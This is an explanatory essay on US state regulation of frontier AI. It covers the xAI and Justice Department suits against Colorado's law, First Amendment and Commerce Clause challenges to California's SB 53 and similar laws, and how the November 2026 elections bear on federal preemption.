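Colorado's 2024 law required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to guard against algorithmic discrimination in decisions about jobs, education, health care and similar matters. xAI sued on April 9, 2026, before the law was due to take effect on June 30. xAI argued that the law would force it to redesign or retrain its model, Grok, to express the state's views on fairness, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). xAI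 also objected to the law's disclosure duties and to its coverage of systems built and used outside Colorado.

The Justice Department instead based its claim on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. It argued that Colorado required companies to prevent unintended discriminatory effects while allowing some discrimination that promotes diversity, according to CNA's *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law*. Its lawyers also said the law endangered the country's position as "the global AI leader", according to *Justice Department joins Elon Musk’s xAI in effort to block Colorado AI* (Prentzel, 2026). That concern is a reason for Congress to act, but it isn't a test of whether the law is constitutional.

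On May 14, before a court had ruled on either complaint, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law built around notices to the public. The suits probably added pressure, but they weren't the only cause, since legislators had already been trying to amend the old law. The administration got rid of a law it disliked but gained no precedent to use against other states.

Most of the Colorado arguments would not work against a frontier transparency law. SB 53 doesn't require companies to consider race or sex, so the equal protection claim would not apply. It also doesn't dictate what a model says, so xAI's complaint about redesigning Grok would not apply. A challenger could still raise the arguments about compelled disclosure and interstate commerce.

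### Whether a state can make a company publish its safety plan

The First Amendment restricts laws that force people to speak as well as laws that silence them. The outcome of a challenge to a disclosure duty often depends on which test the court applies:

- The factual-disclosure test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). A state may make a business give "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells, if the duty reasonably serves a legitimate purpose and isn't unduly burdensome. States usually win under this test.
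- Strict scrutiny applies to most other laws that dictate the content of speech. The state must prove that it has a compelling interest and that the law is narrowly tailored to serve it. States usually lose.

(An intermediate test covers some other rules on commercial speech.)

A state defending its law would argue that a framework describes the company's own practices, such as which tests it runs and how it guards model weights. The company chooses what the framework promises and may redact trade secrets. Governments have long required similar disclosures about drugs, chemicals and company finances. Several leading developers also published safety frameworks before any state told them to.

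A challenger would reply that a framework is not an advertisement or a product label, and that the danger of AI is controversial. A developer that thinks the risk of AI catastrophe is exaggerated must still publish how it assesses and limits that risk.

The challenger's best precedent is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which the federal appeals court covering California blocked parts of a state social media law. The law made platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The judges applied strict scrutiny because the reports would reveal a company's opinions on controversial subjects. California could answer that those reports concerned judgments about users' speech, whereas a frontier framework concerns the safety of a product.

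Some duties in SB 53 are more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than others. A report that someone stole model weights and people died is a statement of fact. An assessment of catastrophic risk contains much more opinion, and the framework falls somewhere in between. Under strict scrutiny, preventing mass deaths would surely count as a compelling interest, but a challenger could argue that confidential filings with the state would serve it just as well. California would have to show why the public needs to see the documents, perhaps because outside experts can find weaknesses that a small state office would miss.

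A court seems more likely to uphold the framework duty than to strike it down, though *X Corp.* makes its being struck down a real risk in California. That decision doesn't bind judges in New York and Illinois, which are in other federal circuits, so courts in different states could rule differently on the same text. If courts struck down only the publication duties, companies might still have to report incidents.

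The federal government is also poorly placed to bring a free-speech challenge, because the speech rights belong to the companies. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and SB 315, and OpenAI endorsed SB 315, so neither is an obvious plaintiff. A developer that opposes the laws, as xAI opposed Colorado's, would be a more natural plaintiff.

### Interstate commerce after the pork case

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts infer that states may not obstruct that commerce even where Congress has not acted, a rule called the dormant Commerce Clause. It mainly forbids laws that favor a state's own businesses over out-of-state businesses.

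Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), courts can still strike down a law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Challengers also used to argue that a state law was invalid if it controlled business in other states, whatever its purpose.

The Supreme Court rejected the broad form of that last argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs confined in ways it considered cruel, so farmers in other states had to change their barns to keep selling there. All nine justices agreed that such effects outside California did not by themselves make the law invalid.

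The pork producers also lost on the *Pike* test, but only narrowly. Five justices thought they had plausibly claimed a substantial burden. One of the five, Amy Coney Barrett, voted against them anyway because she didn't think judges could weigh farmers' costs against Californians' moral objections. The other four would have let the case continue.

A duty to publish a safety framework easily satisfies the discrimination rule. The frontier laws use the same thresholds for local and outside companies, and California's law burdens companies based in California the most.

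The *Pike* test also favors the states, because writing one document costs a large developer little and residents learn about risks to their lives. None of the three laws requires a developer to train a separate model for each state, so Frazier's objection to that burden doesn't change the result. A challenger has a better argument against the later laws, which add little for residents who can already read the frameworks published under California's law. In response, Illinois could point to its audit, its incident reports and its own power to enforce.

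*Ross* left some room to challenge a law that directly regulates dealings with no connection to the state. California's act is more vulnerable to such a challenge than New York's because it isn't limited to models with a link to the state. A developer based elsewhere that used a model only inside its own offices could argue that California has no authority to demand a risk summary from it. California could fix this by copying New York's limit, which would have almost no effect on the companies the law now covers.

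### What the November 2026 elections changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. They will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. More than half of voters said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centers had weighed heavily in their choice. Because the question combined AI with data centers, some of those voters may have cared more about electricity bills than about catastrophic risk.

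From January, Republicans will need Democratic votes to pass preemption, even in a budget bill. But Democrats can't pass a strong federal law alone either, because they are four votes short of the 60 that most bills need in the Senate. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, and they are 31 votes short of that in a full House and 11 short in the Senate. The same obstacles apply to cancelling the executive order by statute, which Senate Democrats proposed in December 2025, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*.

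A law that displaces the state frontier rules therefore still needs support from both parties. Trahan's floor is now the more likely starting point in the House, but Republican senators and the president have little reason to accept a bill that lets California go further. They might accept one if companies pressed hard enough for any federal law. In September, 26 attorneys general from both parties also asked Congress for a comprehensive framework on AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026).

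Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. They also won attorney general's offices from Republicans in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. All three comprehensive frontier laws came from states under full Democratic control, so these results could bring more bills in 2027. They also leave the White House with fewer governors of its own party to call. But legislators in most Democratic states introduced no frontier bill in 2025 or 2026, and new governors may care more about data centers or chatbots.

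For 2027, Becerra has promised to work on stronger rules in California, and Representative Doug Fiefia plans to bring back his frontier bill in Utah. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia told a panel in Washington on December 1 that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Until it does, he wants states free to act, and he objected to freezing their laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI".
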